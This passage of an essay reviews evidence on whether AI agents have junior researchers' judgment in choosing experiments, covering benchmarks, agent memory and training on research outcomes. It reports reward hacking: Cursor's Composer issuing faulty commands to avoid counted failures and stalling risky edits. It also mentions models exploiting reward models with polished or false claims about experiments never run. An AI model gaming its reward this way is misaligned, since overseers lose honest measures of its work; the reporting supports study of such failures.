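On TasteVal, Opus 5 matched the human experts, with a multiplier of 1.29 and a margin of error that includes 1. On TASTE, it scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own opinion, so the wording of the request changed its score by as much as the margin of error. Both scores were well below the human figure.

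Feedback probably explains most of the difference. A typical Opus 5 attempt at a TasteVal task involved about 22 experiments, and the model saw the result of each before planning the next, so one bad choice wasted an hour or two out of forty. In TASTE it made a single choice and never learned whether it was right. The ranking in rTaste was also a single choice, and agents did poorly there too. Choosing well with feedback takes some taste, but it also rewards responding quickly to results, which models are good at.

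The other difference is that TasteVal scores a model on how well its solution works, whereas TASTE scores it on whether it agrees with a researcher. A model with excellent judgment could still do badly on TASTE if the researchers were poor judges of which ideas would work.

### Whether people's first impressions of ideas hold up

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid researchers to carry out ideas from human experts and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the agent's ideas higher than the experts'. For the new study, 43 researchers each received a random idea on a topic they knew, 19 of them from humans and 24 from the agent, without being told the source. They had three months, worked about 103 hours each on average, and could adjust the details of an experiment but not the main method. Then 58 reviewers, who also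 did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

| Average score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Si and colleagues found that the model's ideas lost their whole advantage once researchers had carried them out. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead on average, but with only 43 projects that lead could be chance. The researchers given human ideas also spent longer on them (113 hours, against 94 for the model's ideas), which may have helped a little.

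Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, is much weaker than those in the other tests, so its ideas are poor evidence about what models propose now. The finding about the reviewers is less likely to be out of date. The ideas that excited these experienced reviewers on paper were often not the ones that worked. In most cases, scores from before and after the ideas were tried were only weakly related, and among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated slightly less exciting afterwards.

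This matters for TASTE because models wrote all of its proposals, and reviewers misjudged model-written ideas most. TASTE's researchers discussed the proposals and dropped the cases they were unsure of, so their judgments are probably better than those from a single reading. But they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The 77% therefore measures how much researchers share one another's first impressions, and a model that scored 60% could in principle be choosing better ideas than they did.

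Some tests avoid the problem by using existing papers. One is TastyBench, which Parv Mahajan and two co-authors published in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn describe it as ranking finished papers, and Baig and colleagues list it among tests that use how many citations papers receive and how quickly. Citations provide a standard that doesn't depend on ten people's opinions, but they are a doubtful measure of judgment, for the reasons discussed with Sinatra and colleagues' *Q*. A model may also have read about a paper's success during training and be remembering the answer.

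### Who the people in these tests were

| Test | What the chooser decides | What counts as right | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Which of two proposals is better | One researcher's preference after a discussion | Ten researchers with six months to four years in AI safety |
| TasteVal | Which experiment to run next | The score of the final solution | 24 experts with experience directly related to the task |
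| rTaste | Which of its own five experiments is most worth pursuing | Three models' ratings after the experiments ran | None |
| *The Ideation–Execution Gap* | What idea to propose | Reviewers' scores after researchers carried out the idea | Experts who wrote the human ideas |

TASTE comes closest to including junior researchers, because some of its judges probably were junior. Four years in the field is shorter than many PhDs, and someone with six months would be an intern or a first-year student in most laboratories. The judges came from Constellation, a research centre, and MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. Baig and colleagues call them experienced, which is fair for a young field, and a few may also have had years of research elsewhere. But the results aren't split by experience, and one person supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. We can't tell how often the newest judges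 agreed with the others. If it was 60% of the time rather than 77%, Fable 5 would be level with them.

The judges used a scale that refers directly to juniors, where 3 means an idea that a research fellow might plausibly pitch over lunch, 2 means weak for a human, and 5 means the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Of 1,071 ratings, 51% were 3 or higher and 2% were 5. This gives some support to the claim that model-written ideas reach a junior researcher's level. But the judges were comparing the proposals with their memories of fellows, which can be unreliable. The proposals had also been filtered from 80 per question to three, partly by a step that favoured ideas resembling professionals' proposals.

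TasteVal's 24 experts might also have included a few early-career researchers, but Jaffe and Sherburn do not report results by seniority. Their standard uses only the best attempt on each task, so a junior who did badly would not affect it.

People who say agents have the same skill profile as junior researchers usually mean that both are better at execution than at taste. None of these tests checks that claim, because that would require scores on both skills from the same people and the same agents.

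### A test that would include juniors

Most of the pieces for such a test already exist. It would need three groups of people, such as first-year PhD students, students about to finish, and researchers ten years past their PhD, along with several agents. Everyone would do three things:

1. **Carry out experiments that somebody else has designed.** This would measure execution.
2. **Choose experiments for a fixed problem while a standard agent carries them out.** This is what TasteVal does now, with juniors added.
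3. **Read a new paper, propose five experiments and rank them.** A standard agent would then run all of them, as in rTaste, and experienced researchers who did not know who had proposed each experiment would rate the results.

Suppose first-year students score 60% of what senior researchers achieve on the first part and 30% on the third, while an agent scores 150% and 75%. The level claim would be wrong, because the agent far outscores the students, but the profile claim would be right, because both score twice as high on execution as on choosing. If the agent instead scored 150% on the first two parts and 30% on the third, no group of students would be likely to have the same profile, because the second part already requires a good deal of judgment. Present results point somewhat towards this second outcome, but they come from different tests with different people.

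The test would have to be much larger than TASTE. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a group that picks the better of two ideas 70% of the time and one that picks it 60% of the time, each group would need to make about 360 independent comparisons. Twenty students judging 18 pairs each would be enough, if all the pairs were different. Most of the money would go on people's time, because the experiments would be cheap. In rTaste, a single agent's five experiments cost about $15, including running the agent itself, so 720 experiments would cost a little over $2,000.

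Kanke suggests also giving each agent a fixed budget to divide among its own ideas, and letting it change the split after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget. This would be closer to the choice a supervisor faces, because money spent on one idea can't be spent on the others.

This test could show that a student or an agent picks small experiments that work and that experts find valuable a few weeks later. Even so, it would leave out the hardest part of taste, choosing questions that matter to the field, because that would take years to judge for students and agents alike.

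## Do agents learn from experience as an apprentice does?

Agents with fixed weights improve at a task they repeat if the scaffold gives them a record of their earlier attempts. In one test that gave quick, clear scores, the best of them improved more than the average college student. But the model itself doesn't change, so an agent tends to lose any lesson that nobody has written down.

The tests of taste compared agents and people at one point in time, but the growth claim is about how later experience affects an agent's judgment.

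### Tao's complaint, two years later

In the Atlantic interview, Tao called learning a key difference between graduate students and AI. He said that after being corrected, a model sometimes "snaps back" to what it tried before, and that he had to start over with each new session. He said he was more patient with students because even one who fails a task completely can learn from it. He guessed that his feedback might make up 0.00001 percent of the next model's training data.

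Within a session, models still revert to behavior they were told to change. Schwartz's agent returned to textbook conventions in December 2025 after he had told it to use others. Starting each session from nothing is less of a problem than it was, because most research scaffolds now keep notes. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a debugging assistant without notes that on Monday retries the same fix that crashed the program on Friday.

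### Five ways to carry a lesson forward

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raised a score by 0.4 points. Its supervisor replies that this is noise, because the score varies by 0.6 points between identical runs. An apprentice would probably remember the remark and become warier of small gains on other tests too. An agent can retain the lesson in five ways.

*Working context* is the text that the model reads before each step. It holds the supervisor's exact words, and the result that prompted them, for the rest of the session. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, describes how well this can work when he writes essays with a model. The first few paragraphs it suggests are bad, but its suggestions become good after he rewrites them and shows it his versions. All of that understanding disappears when the session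 ends.

An apprenticeship lasts much longer than a model's context can cover. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, or 25 novels. Spread over the 1,125 working days of a five-year doctorate, that is only about 1,300 words a day. Scaffolds therefore condense older material, and the reasons behind earlier work are easily lost. Patel says that Claude Code often undid an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary had left out the explanation.

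*Written notes* remain after the session ends. The agent can write in a project file that gains under 0.6 points on this test are noise. The supervisor can read and correct that conclusion, but the note does not preserve whatever first made her suspicious. Transformer compares a model with notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

*Reusable instructions* turn the lesson into a procedure, such as a script that runs the old method five times before comparing anything with it. The agent then does the right thing even if it doesn't know why. But without knowing why, it may also waste hours repeating runs when a 20-point gain is obviously real.

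*Retrieval* keeps full records of past work and lets the agent search them. This loses much less, and it preserves details that nobody thought important at the time. But the agent has to know when to search. If a gain of 0.4 points doesn't seem suspicious, the agent has no reason to look for the last time this happened. Much of what the nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example knew was which signs should worry them, and a searchable archive helps least with that kind of tacit knowledge.

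*Weight updates* change the model itself, so a trained model could treat small gains cautiously without a reminder. This is the closest equivalent to how an apprentice learns, but it is also the hardest to do. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so training on something new can overwrite what it learned before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

Someone also has to decide what lesson to draw from feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply from a user may imply several changes, each suited to different tasks, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. The supervisor's remark could be about this test, all small gains, or how she likes to receive results. An apprentice can usually work out which she meant, or ask.

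### The argument about the saxophone

Patel thinks a model can learn as an employee does only if the model itself changes. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt and sending her away at the first mistake. The next student, who has never played either, gets written instructions. He says nobody will play Charlie Parker from reading the instructions, however good they become. He repeated the argument in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, when agents with notes files were already common.

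Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. In a passage that Willison copied onto his weblog, he said to think of an agent "almost like an employee or an intern" and ask why people don't yet give it that person's work. Part of his answer was "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". He expected fixing this and other weaknesses to take about a decade. His broader verdict that agents "just don't work" is now outdated, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic hand them a large share of their work, but his point about memory doesn't depend on that verdict.

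The saxophone example helps Patel's case because playing the instrument is a physical skill. Research judgment may be easier to write down, as the nurses' knowledge proved to be once researchers questioned them. A model has also already read most of what people have written about research, so it is more like an experienced clarinettist picking up a saxophone than a beginner. Such a player could learn a good deal from a page of advice.

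Patel's examples from his own work are harder for his critics to answer. He spent over a hundred hours building tools for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated the results 5 out of 10. His human editors became very good without a manual, by noticing many small things about what the audience liked. Choosing a research question is probably more like picking a clip than following a laboratory protocol.

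Several people have replied that ordinary engineering will be enough. *Prosaic Continual Learning* observes that writing notes for a later session is functionally the same as summarising a long one, which AI companies already train models to do well. On that view, memory should keep improving without a breakthrough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, says that outside coding, missing context holds agents back more than missing intelligence does, and that much of this looks quick to solve. He also says in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stays solved. This favors notes over apprentices, since a student who has mastered a technique takes it with her when she graduates.

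Patel and his critics are partly talking about different things. Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, also says that models without continual learning could still transform the economy, which could be true even if they never learned as students do.

### How much agents gain from repeated attempts

*Evo-Memory* (2025) distinguishes recalling a past conversation from reusing experience to do a later task better. Only the second resembles what an apprentice does, and until recently few tests measured it.

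In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning with 20 text games whose rules go against common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players have to infer the rules from what happens. In each of three separate runs, an agent played every game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest games, with its weights fixed throughout. Li and colleagues also paid college students to play, with 21 to 30 students on each game.

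The table shows scores on a scale where 100 is a reference score for very good play. The last column is the average of a player's last two or three attempts minus the average of the first two or three.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, keeping nothing between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, given the full record of earlier attempts | 60.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
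| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

The first row shows the problem Tao complained about, that without a record the model starts again every time and gets no better. When it had the record and a good scaffold, it improved more than the best students did.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the top human scores are still higher than the agents', but I would not put much weight on a lead of 2.5 points.

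The "best student" is a different person on each game, picked from more than twenty after they had played, while the agent's figure is an average over three runs. The agents also had an advantage, because they could write programs to work out the rules and the students could not use code or AI tools.

Li and colleagues also found that, in games that stayed the same, students varied their play more from one attempt to the next than agents did. After a worse score, students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time and agents 22%, but the student figure comes from only 39 cases, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

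An agent's notes can mislead it. In the logs of a game about combining gems, one agent using Opus 5 failed to combine jade and opal. Its method turned experience into written instructions, and these soon told it never to try a whole range of combinations, most of them untested, including one that would have worked. A method that kept only step-by-step workflows from successful attempts produced almost no improvement on average across three models. Keeping the full record did better on most measures, though with Opus 5 alone, some methods that wrote summaries scored slightly higher. *EvoMemBench* (2026), which compared 15 memory methods, likewise found that giving a model a long context remained highly competitive and that no form of memory worked best everywhere.

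An apprentice's lessons also have to apply to new cases. In half of the games, Li and colleagues changed the characters, objects or layout between attempts but kept the rules. Opus 5 gained 4.1 points per attempt without these changes and 3.5 with them, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 without them and 2.2 with them. In a game about choosing dishes for a fussy king, a small model noted down a position on the menu and kept ordering from it after the menu changed. Opus 5 worked out which features the king liked and chose dishes with those features from the new menus. Stronger models seem better at recording why something worked, which makes a lesson useful in new cases.

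Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested agents on something closer to office work. The agents handled 97 customer requests at a simulated bank, with about 700 policy documents to search, and went through the whole set four times. After each conversation, the agent could save a short rule for later. Some agents found out only whether they had succeeded, while others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

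An agent using the open model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as one with no memory when it knew only whether it had passed or failed, and 2.6 times as often when it received corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to an average of 39.7% over four rounds, including the first, when its memory was empty. If Sonnet 5 scored its usual 24.8% in that round, it averaged about 45% in the other three.

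These gains are real, but they are on the same 97 requests, and the corrections were in effect the answers, so the failures are more informative. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the requests. After corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once and never solved the other 62. A supervisor would worry about a trainee who saw the right answer and then failed the same case again. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, although they released their data.

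The agents in these two studies weren't doing research. They got clear feedback within minutes, a condition in which people also learn quickly, and they didn't have to learn which questions are worth asking.

### Models that change while people use them

A few companies already update a model's weights from use. The clearest example is Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it trains its model, Composer, on what users do:

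1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version.
2. It turns users' reactions into scores, for example according to whether they kept an edit.
3. It adjusts all the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.
4. It tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures.

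Composer does learn on the job in a sense, but it learns little from any single user. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. A 200-token correction among two billion tokens would make up 0.00001 percent of the total, the same share Tao guessed for his own feedback. Cursor has cut the wait for the next version to a few hours, but this has not given any one user's advice more weight.

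Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor didn't intend. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model issued a faulty command. The model then began issuing faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking users to clarify. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the scoring. Such problems would be harder to catch in research, because it takes more than an hour to find out whether an experiment was a good idea.

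Other companies want to teach a model how a particular workplace operates. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 staff, lets customers connect an openly available model to their own software, collect feedback on its work and retrain it automatically. Its founders compare today's models to very clever graduate students in their first job, in an economy that pays for thirty years of experience. The product depends on models improving with experience, but there are no published measurements yet of how much they improve.

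There are good reasons why most companies keep weights fixed:

- **Safety testing.** As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains, a model that keeps updating will have different weights after six months from the ones its developer tested.
- **Cost.** Serving a model is cheap partly because thousands of requests share the same weights. Patel estimates that one person with a private, fully updated copy might pay over 100 times as much for computing. Small add-on sets of weights, known as LoRA adapters, would avoid most of this, but Transformer reports that they cannot handle large changes in skill.
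- **Forgetting.** *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets what sounds like an easy task, teaching a model 20 facts one at a time while keeping the earlier ones usable. It is a serious test because every update starts from weights that the previous updates have changed.

Google researchers have proposed new designs in which some parts of a model update quickly while others stay stable. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that one of these designs, Nested Learning, probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". He thinks a system that learned at a human level would have to gather its own lessons from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas had predicted that a satisfying solution to continual learning would arrive in 2026. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh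 Podcast, Patel expected companies to release something called continual learning within a year, but thought that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years.

### One student and a thousand copies

A student gains one person's experience, whereas a model can run as thousands of copies that could pool theirs. Patel himself thinks a model that really learned on the job would be enormously powerful, because it could combine what its copies learned in every job.

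Notes can already do some of this. Suppose 30% of projects that begin with an unexplained result succeed, compared with 20% of other projects. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 290 projects of each kind. The student in the earlier example sees about 45 projects in five years, including her colleagues'. A company whose agents finished a thousand projects a year, half of each kind, would have enough in about seven months. Its agents could then learn a rule for choosing projects that no individual researcher has enough experience to discover.

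The records would also include failures, which are rarely published. But laboratories may not want to share their records with a company that also serves their rivals. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

A thousand copies of one model are also less varied than a thousand students, who make different mistakes partly because they have different supervisors. In Kanke's study, agents built on four different models all proposed the same first experiment for one paper. If every copy drops the same kind of idea early, their shared store will hold no evidence that such ideas would have worked.

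Shared notes can also outlast the model that wrote them. Tablan and colleagues gave each of their two models the rules that the other had written. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with Sonnet 5's rules, and Sonnet 5's rose by about 7 points with Mistral Large's. A laboratory could therefore change models and keep much of what the old one had recorded. The rules transfer because they are in plain language, so lessons that nobody managed to write down don't carry over.

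Running more copies of an agent does not shorten the wait for an outcome. If it takes ten years to see whether a question mattered to the field, a thousand agents have to wait as long as one student does. Companies replace their models much sooner than that, so the model that chose the question would no longer be in use by the time the answer came.

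## Would further training give agents the judgment they lack?

Newer models are much better than older ones at choosing experiments when results come back within hours, but there is little sign yet that they are getting better at choosing research questions. Published attempts to train models on research decisions have so far taught them to repeat safe ideas or imitate what researchers did.

Notes can improve an agent without changing its weights, but people who expect agents to become independent researchers are mostly counting on newly trained models.

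### What the forecasts assume

Schwartz makes the most explicit forecast, that models will reach PhD or postdoc level by March 2027. On his scale, models gained a year of graduate school in the last four months of 2025. At that pace, the next fifteen months would add nearly four more years, enough to take a second-year student to the end of a doctorate. He calls this "blunt extrapolation" and says he isn't sure how models will get there. Experts might have to train them, or the models might train themselves.

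The extrapolation has only two points, GPT-5's ability to do Harvard coursework and Schwartz's project with Claude Opus 4.5. Both are at stages that mostly test execution. The four months between them give little idea of how long models will take to reach the third-year stage, where students choose their own direction.

OpenAI expects similar progress, from its intern to an automated researcher by March 2028, a date Altman chose before the intern existed. It describes the researcher as a system that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, but it has not set a test for the researcher as it did for the intern. A system that spent months on questions people had chosen could fit that description, so OpenAI might reach its goal through better execution alone.

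In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic gives a more general reason to expect agents' judgment to improve. Research taste "might be just another AI capability" that systems fail at and then get good at, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. But Anthropic concedes that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could produce the judgment to choose problems.

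Models' earlier progress with jokes and riddles is some evidence that further training would help, but they had plenty of writing about both to learn from. Researchers seldom write about the ideas they dropped, so a model probably needs some other source of feedback to learn research taste.

### What training can reward

Companies improve models at mathematics and coding partly through *reinforcement learning*, the method Cursor uses to update Composer. Training scores each attempt at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when a computer can check thousands of answers in minutes. Research directions are harder to score because their results are late, noisy and mostly disappointing, which also makes it hard for people to develop good intuition.

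Training a model on the results of its own research ideas takes much longer when those results are slow to arrive. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. On one of their two problems, the model proposed 128 ideas in each round, and each idea ran for up to 25 minutes on eight processors. Sixty-eight rounds came to about 8,700 ideas and up to 29,000 processor-hours, but only a little over a day of running time. If each idea had needed a week, the same training would have taken 68 weeks, however many processors the team had, because each round depends on the results of the one before.

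Noisy results can cause training to reward the wrong choice. Suppose a new method is better by 0.4 points on average, and identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.6. If a laboratory runs each method once, the new one scores higher only about 68% of the time. In the remaining cases, training would reward an agent for choosing the worse method.

The rarity of big successes causes a different problem. One kind of idea might always raise a score by 1 point, while another does nothing 95% of the time and raises it by 15 points the other 5%. The second kind gains 0.75 points on average, so training that maximises the average reward will steer the model towards the first. But a laboratory that can try a hundred ideas should prefer the second kind, because at least one of them would almost certainly gain 15 points.

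### Training on the results of ideas

Something very like this happened in the experiment. Si had earlier led *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, in which the ideas that reviewers liked best often failed in practice, so the new study used measured results instead of reviewers' opinions. The two problems were to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes and to improve a method for teaching mathematics to a model. Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, wrote ideas in plain language. An automated system turned each idea into code and ran it, and the result became the reward.

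The average idea improved, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement on either problem. On the mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, still below the original method's 48.0%, partly because ideas whose code failed counted as zero.

On the language-model problem, the model increasingly repeated itself. At first, 51 of its 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard way of normalising the network's signals for another or averaging saved copies of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 were. Si and colleagues also found that the model reasoned less and less before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning were less likely to run successfully, probably because they were more complicated, so brief reasoning and easy ideas received more reward. A student whose supervisor praised only experiments that worked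 the first time might learn the same habit.

The team tried three remedies, including a penalty for proposing similar ideas. None clearly helped in the early rounds, so the team dropped all three.

Models that received no further training did well on the same problems when they could see the results of earlier ideas. Claude and GPT models proposed ideas in batches, combining those that had worked and looking for new ones. Their best result on the mathematics problem was 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford graduate course that had worked on it with the same time limit. This is a rare direct comparison with junior researchers on a measurable target, but the models' score was the best of hundreds of tries. On the other problem, the best human solution reached a set standard after 2.1 minutes of training, while the models' best needed 19.7 minutes.

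These models were stronger than Qwen3-30B, so the comparison doesn't show that searching works better than training. Si and colleagues also didn't test whether the trained model had learned anything general. They gave it a single prompt for each problem, so nobody knows whether it would propose better ideas for a different problem. They warn that the best ideas might not work at a larger scale or on other data.

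### Predicting which ideas are worth running

An agent can write far more ideas than it can test. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a step that chooses which ones to test. At each point in a project, the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions. A *preference model* compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The same openly available model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote and compared the candidates, and its weights stayed fixed throughout.

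Foster and colleagues tried two versions. One read the candidates' plans and code, along with the scores of earlier solutions. The other could also run pilot experiments of up to five minutes. The agents worked on 20 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours each, with ten repeats. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst score any agent obtained and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score |
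|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Reading them | 0.711 |
| Reading them and running short pilots | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 in full, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |

Reading gained about 40% of what a perfect short-term choice would have gained, and pilots gained about 70%. The evidence for these gains is fairly weak. A run with either preference model had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the margin of error extended almost to 50%.

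Foster and colleagues also tested the agents' choices on 1,000 pairs of solutions from earlier projects. By reading the solutions, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the more promising one 65–67% of the time. Accuracy was about 79% with five-minute pilots and only 84% with four-hour pilots. Much of the agents' skill in choosing consisted of running a quick test first, as a good researcher would before committing a week of computing.

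The team developed the method on images, video and audio, and it also worked on text and tables. But the study used only one agent system and one benchmark, and every task had a score. The method also did not improve the model's own judgment.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train agents on such predictions. A *world model* predicts how an experiment will turn out, and the agent learns from the prediction, so fewer real experiments are needed. However, the agent may learn to exploit the world model's mistakes. *TIGER* (2026) describes this problem in a system that learns an individual researcher's taste. A model could get high rewards for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or claims about experiments that nobody had run. *TIGER* tries to prevent this by rewriting the ideas in neutral language and adding separate quality checks.

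### Learning from what researchers did

Published papers leave out most of the decisions behind them. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, recovered some of these decisions from Git, which programmers use to record changes to their code. They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS 2022 to 2025 and selected 599 whose code had a long enough history. A language model then grouped the changes into 13,271 decisions, such as adding a comparison or replacing part of a method. The original researchers had kept 76% of these and abandoned or replaced the rest, so the records include some of the failures that papers omit.

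In the main test, a model read the first one to three decisions of an unfamiliar project and predicted the next one. Another model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 by how closely it resembled what the researchers had done. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 1.33 without help and 1.62 with written advice that another model had drawn from the decisions in 19 other projects. It averaged 1.33 with advice drawn from finished papers and 1.35 with advice drawn from the same decisions in shuffled order. The order of the researchers' decisions apparently contained useful information that their papers lacked.

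Gong and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the records, then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that resembled the real decisions. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51 on projects outside the training set. Of the three studies, this one has the best evidence that a model can learn something about research decisions and apply it to new projects, although all the projects came from one conference.

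The reward is flawed because it measures only how closely a prediction resembles what the researchers did, regardless of whether it worked. The researchers later dropped nearly a quarter of the decisions, yet a model could earn full marks for predicting them. PhD students probably write much of the code behind NeurIPS papers, so a model trained this way may learn how juniors proceed once they and a supervisor have chosen a question. Nobody measured how well a researcher could predict a colleague's next step, so it is hard to say whether 1.62 out of 4 is good.

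Some of the advice was still sensible. It repeatedly suggested building a small test problem to distinguish between mechanisms that could explain a result. Students were slow to develop the skill of looking for alternative explanations, and closely supervised agents often lacked it. In two examples, GPT-5.6 Sol moved from suggesting a remedy to working out which component needed one after it received such advice. However, these examples were selected, and nobody ran the suggested experiments.

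*RSI-Prime* (2026) also divides model-training experiments into separate decisions and links each to the reasoning before it and the work after it. These links could make it easier to reward one good choice in a long project without rewarding everything around it.

### Whether newer models judge better

Companies release new models every few months, so there is already some evidence of how successive models differ. The table shows how results changed on four measures.

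| What the measure covers | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small training program, according to Anthropic | About 3 times as fast (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52 times as fast (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks from staff, according to Anthropic | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher had taken, according to Anthropic | 51% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 64% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
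| Choosing experiments, where 1 matches the best human expert, according to Jaffe and Sherburn | 0.03 (GPT-4) | 2.30 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The first measure is far from an open research question, because the program has to pass fixed checks and the agent can time each version. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

The rise in success on open-ended tasks is weaker evidence of judgment than it sounds, because "open-ended" here means that the engineer could not specify the task clearly. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one debugging setting in about two hours. That took skill, but Claude could tell whether it had succeeded by checking whether the jobs still crashed. Another copy of Claude judged the success rates, and Anthropic warns that the rates can change when staff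 ask for different things.

Only one of Anthropic's measures directly tests research decisions, by having models suggest the next step. Anthropic found 129 moments in sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next, and a Claude model that knew how the session ended compared each proposal with the researcher's choice.

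A score of 51% therefore means that Opus 4.5 did better than a known mistake about half the time. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison between models and people. The trend is more informative, because every model faced the same moments. But a gain of 13 points on 129 cases is only about twice what chance would typically produce, and the judge may prefer proposals that resemble its own. The moments were also choices about how to proceed, such as how to find out why a training run was failing, after somebody had already decided that the investigation was worth doing.

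Jaffe and Sherburn have the longest record, covering 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The amount of computing that the best models saved through good choices doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that (margin of error 1.7 to 5 months). But the quality of the models' final solutions, measured without regard to computing time, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and showed no significant acceleration.

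Both trends can be real, because progress on a task slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 0.9 gets a multiplier of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. If the next model reaches 1.0 in 40 hours, its multiplier is 1. The final score rises only 11%, but measured taste quadruples. Some of the rapid growth since December 2025 may reflect models reaching the stage where small gains take experts a long time.

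Newer models also worked differently. Older models often took their first working solution and tuned its settings. In the last ten of the 40 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, models rarely changed the structure of a method they borrowed. But Jaffe and Sherburn looked through about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs and found none with a component that was new to the literature.

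They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess (that the last score will repeat) and an estimate of the best possible accuracy. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Newer models have therefore improved much faster at choosing experiments with feedback than at predicting results, though the two measures use different scales. This also matters for training with a world model, because an agent can't learn more from a world model than the world model can predict.

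No similar record exists for choosing between untested proposals. The 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored so close to chance that a trend from older to newer models would be very hard to see.

### What to expect from the next models

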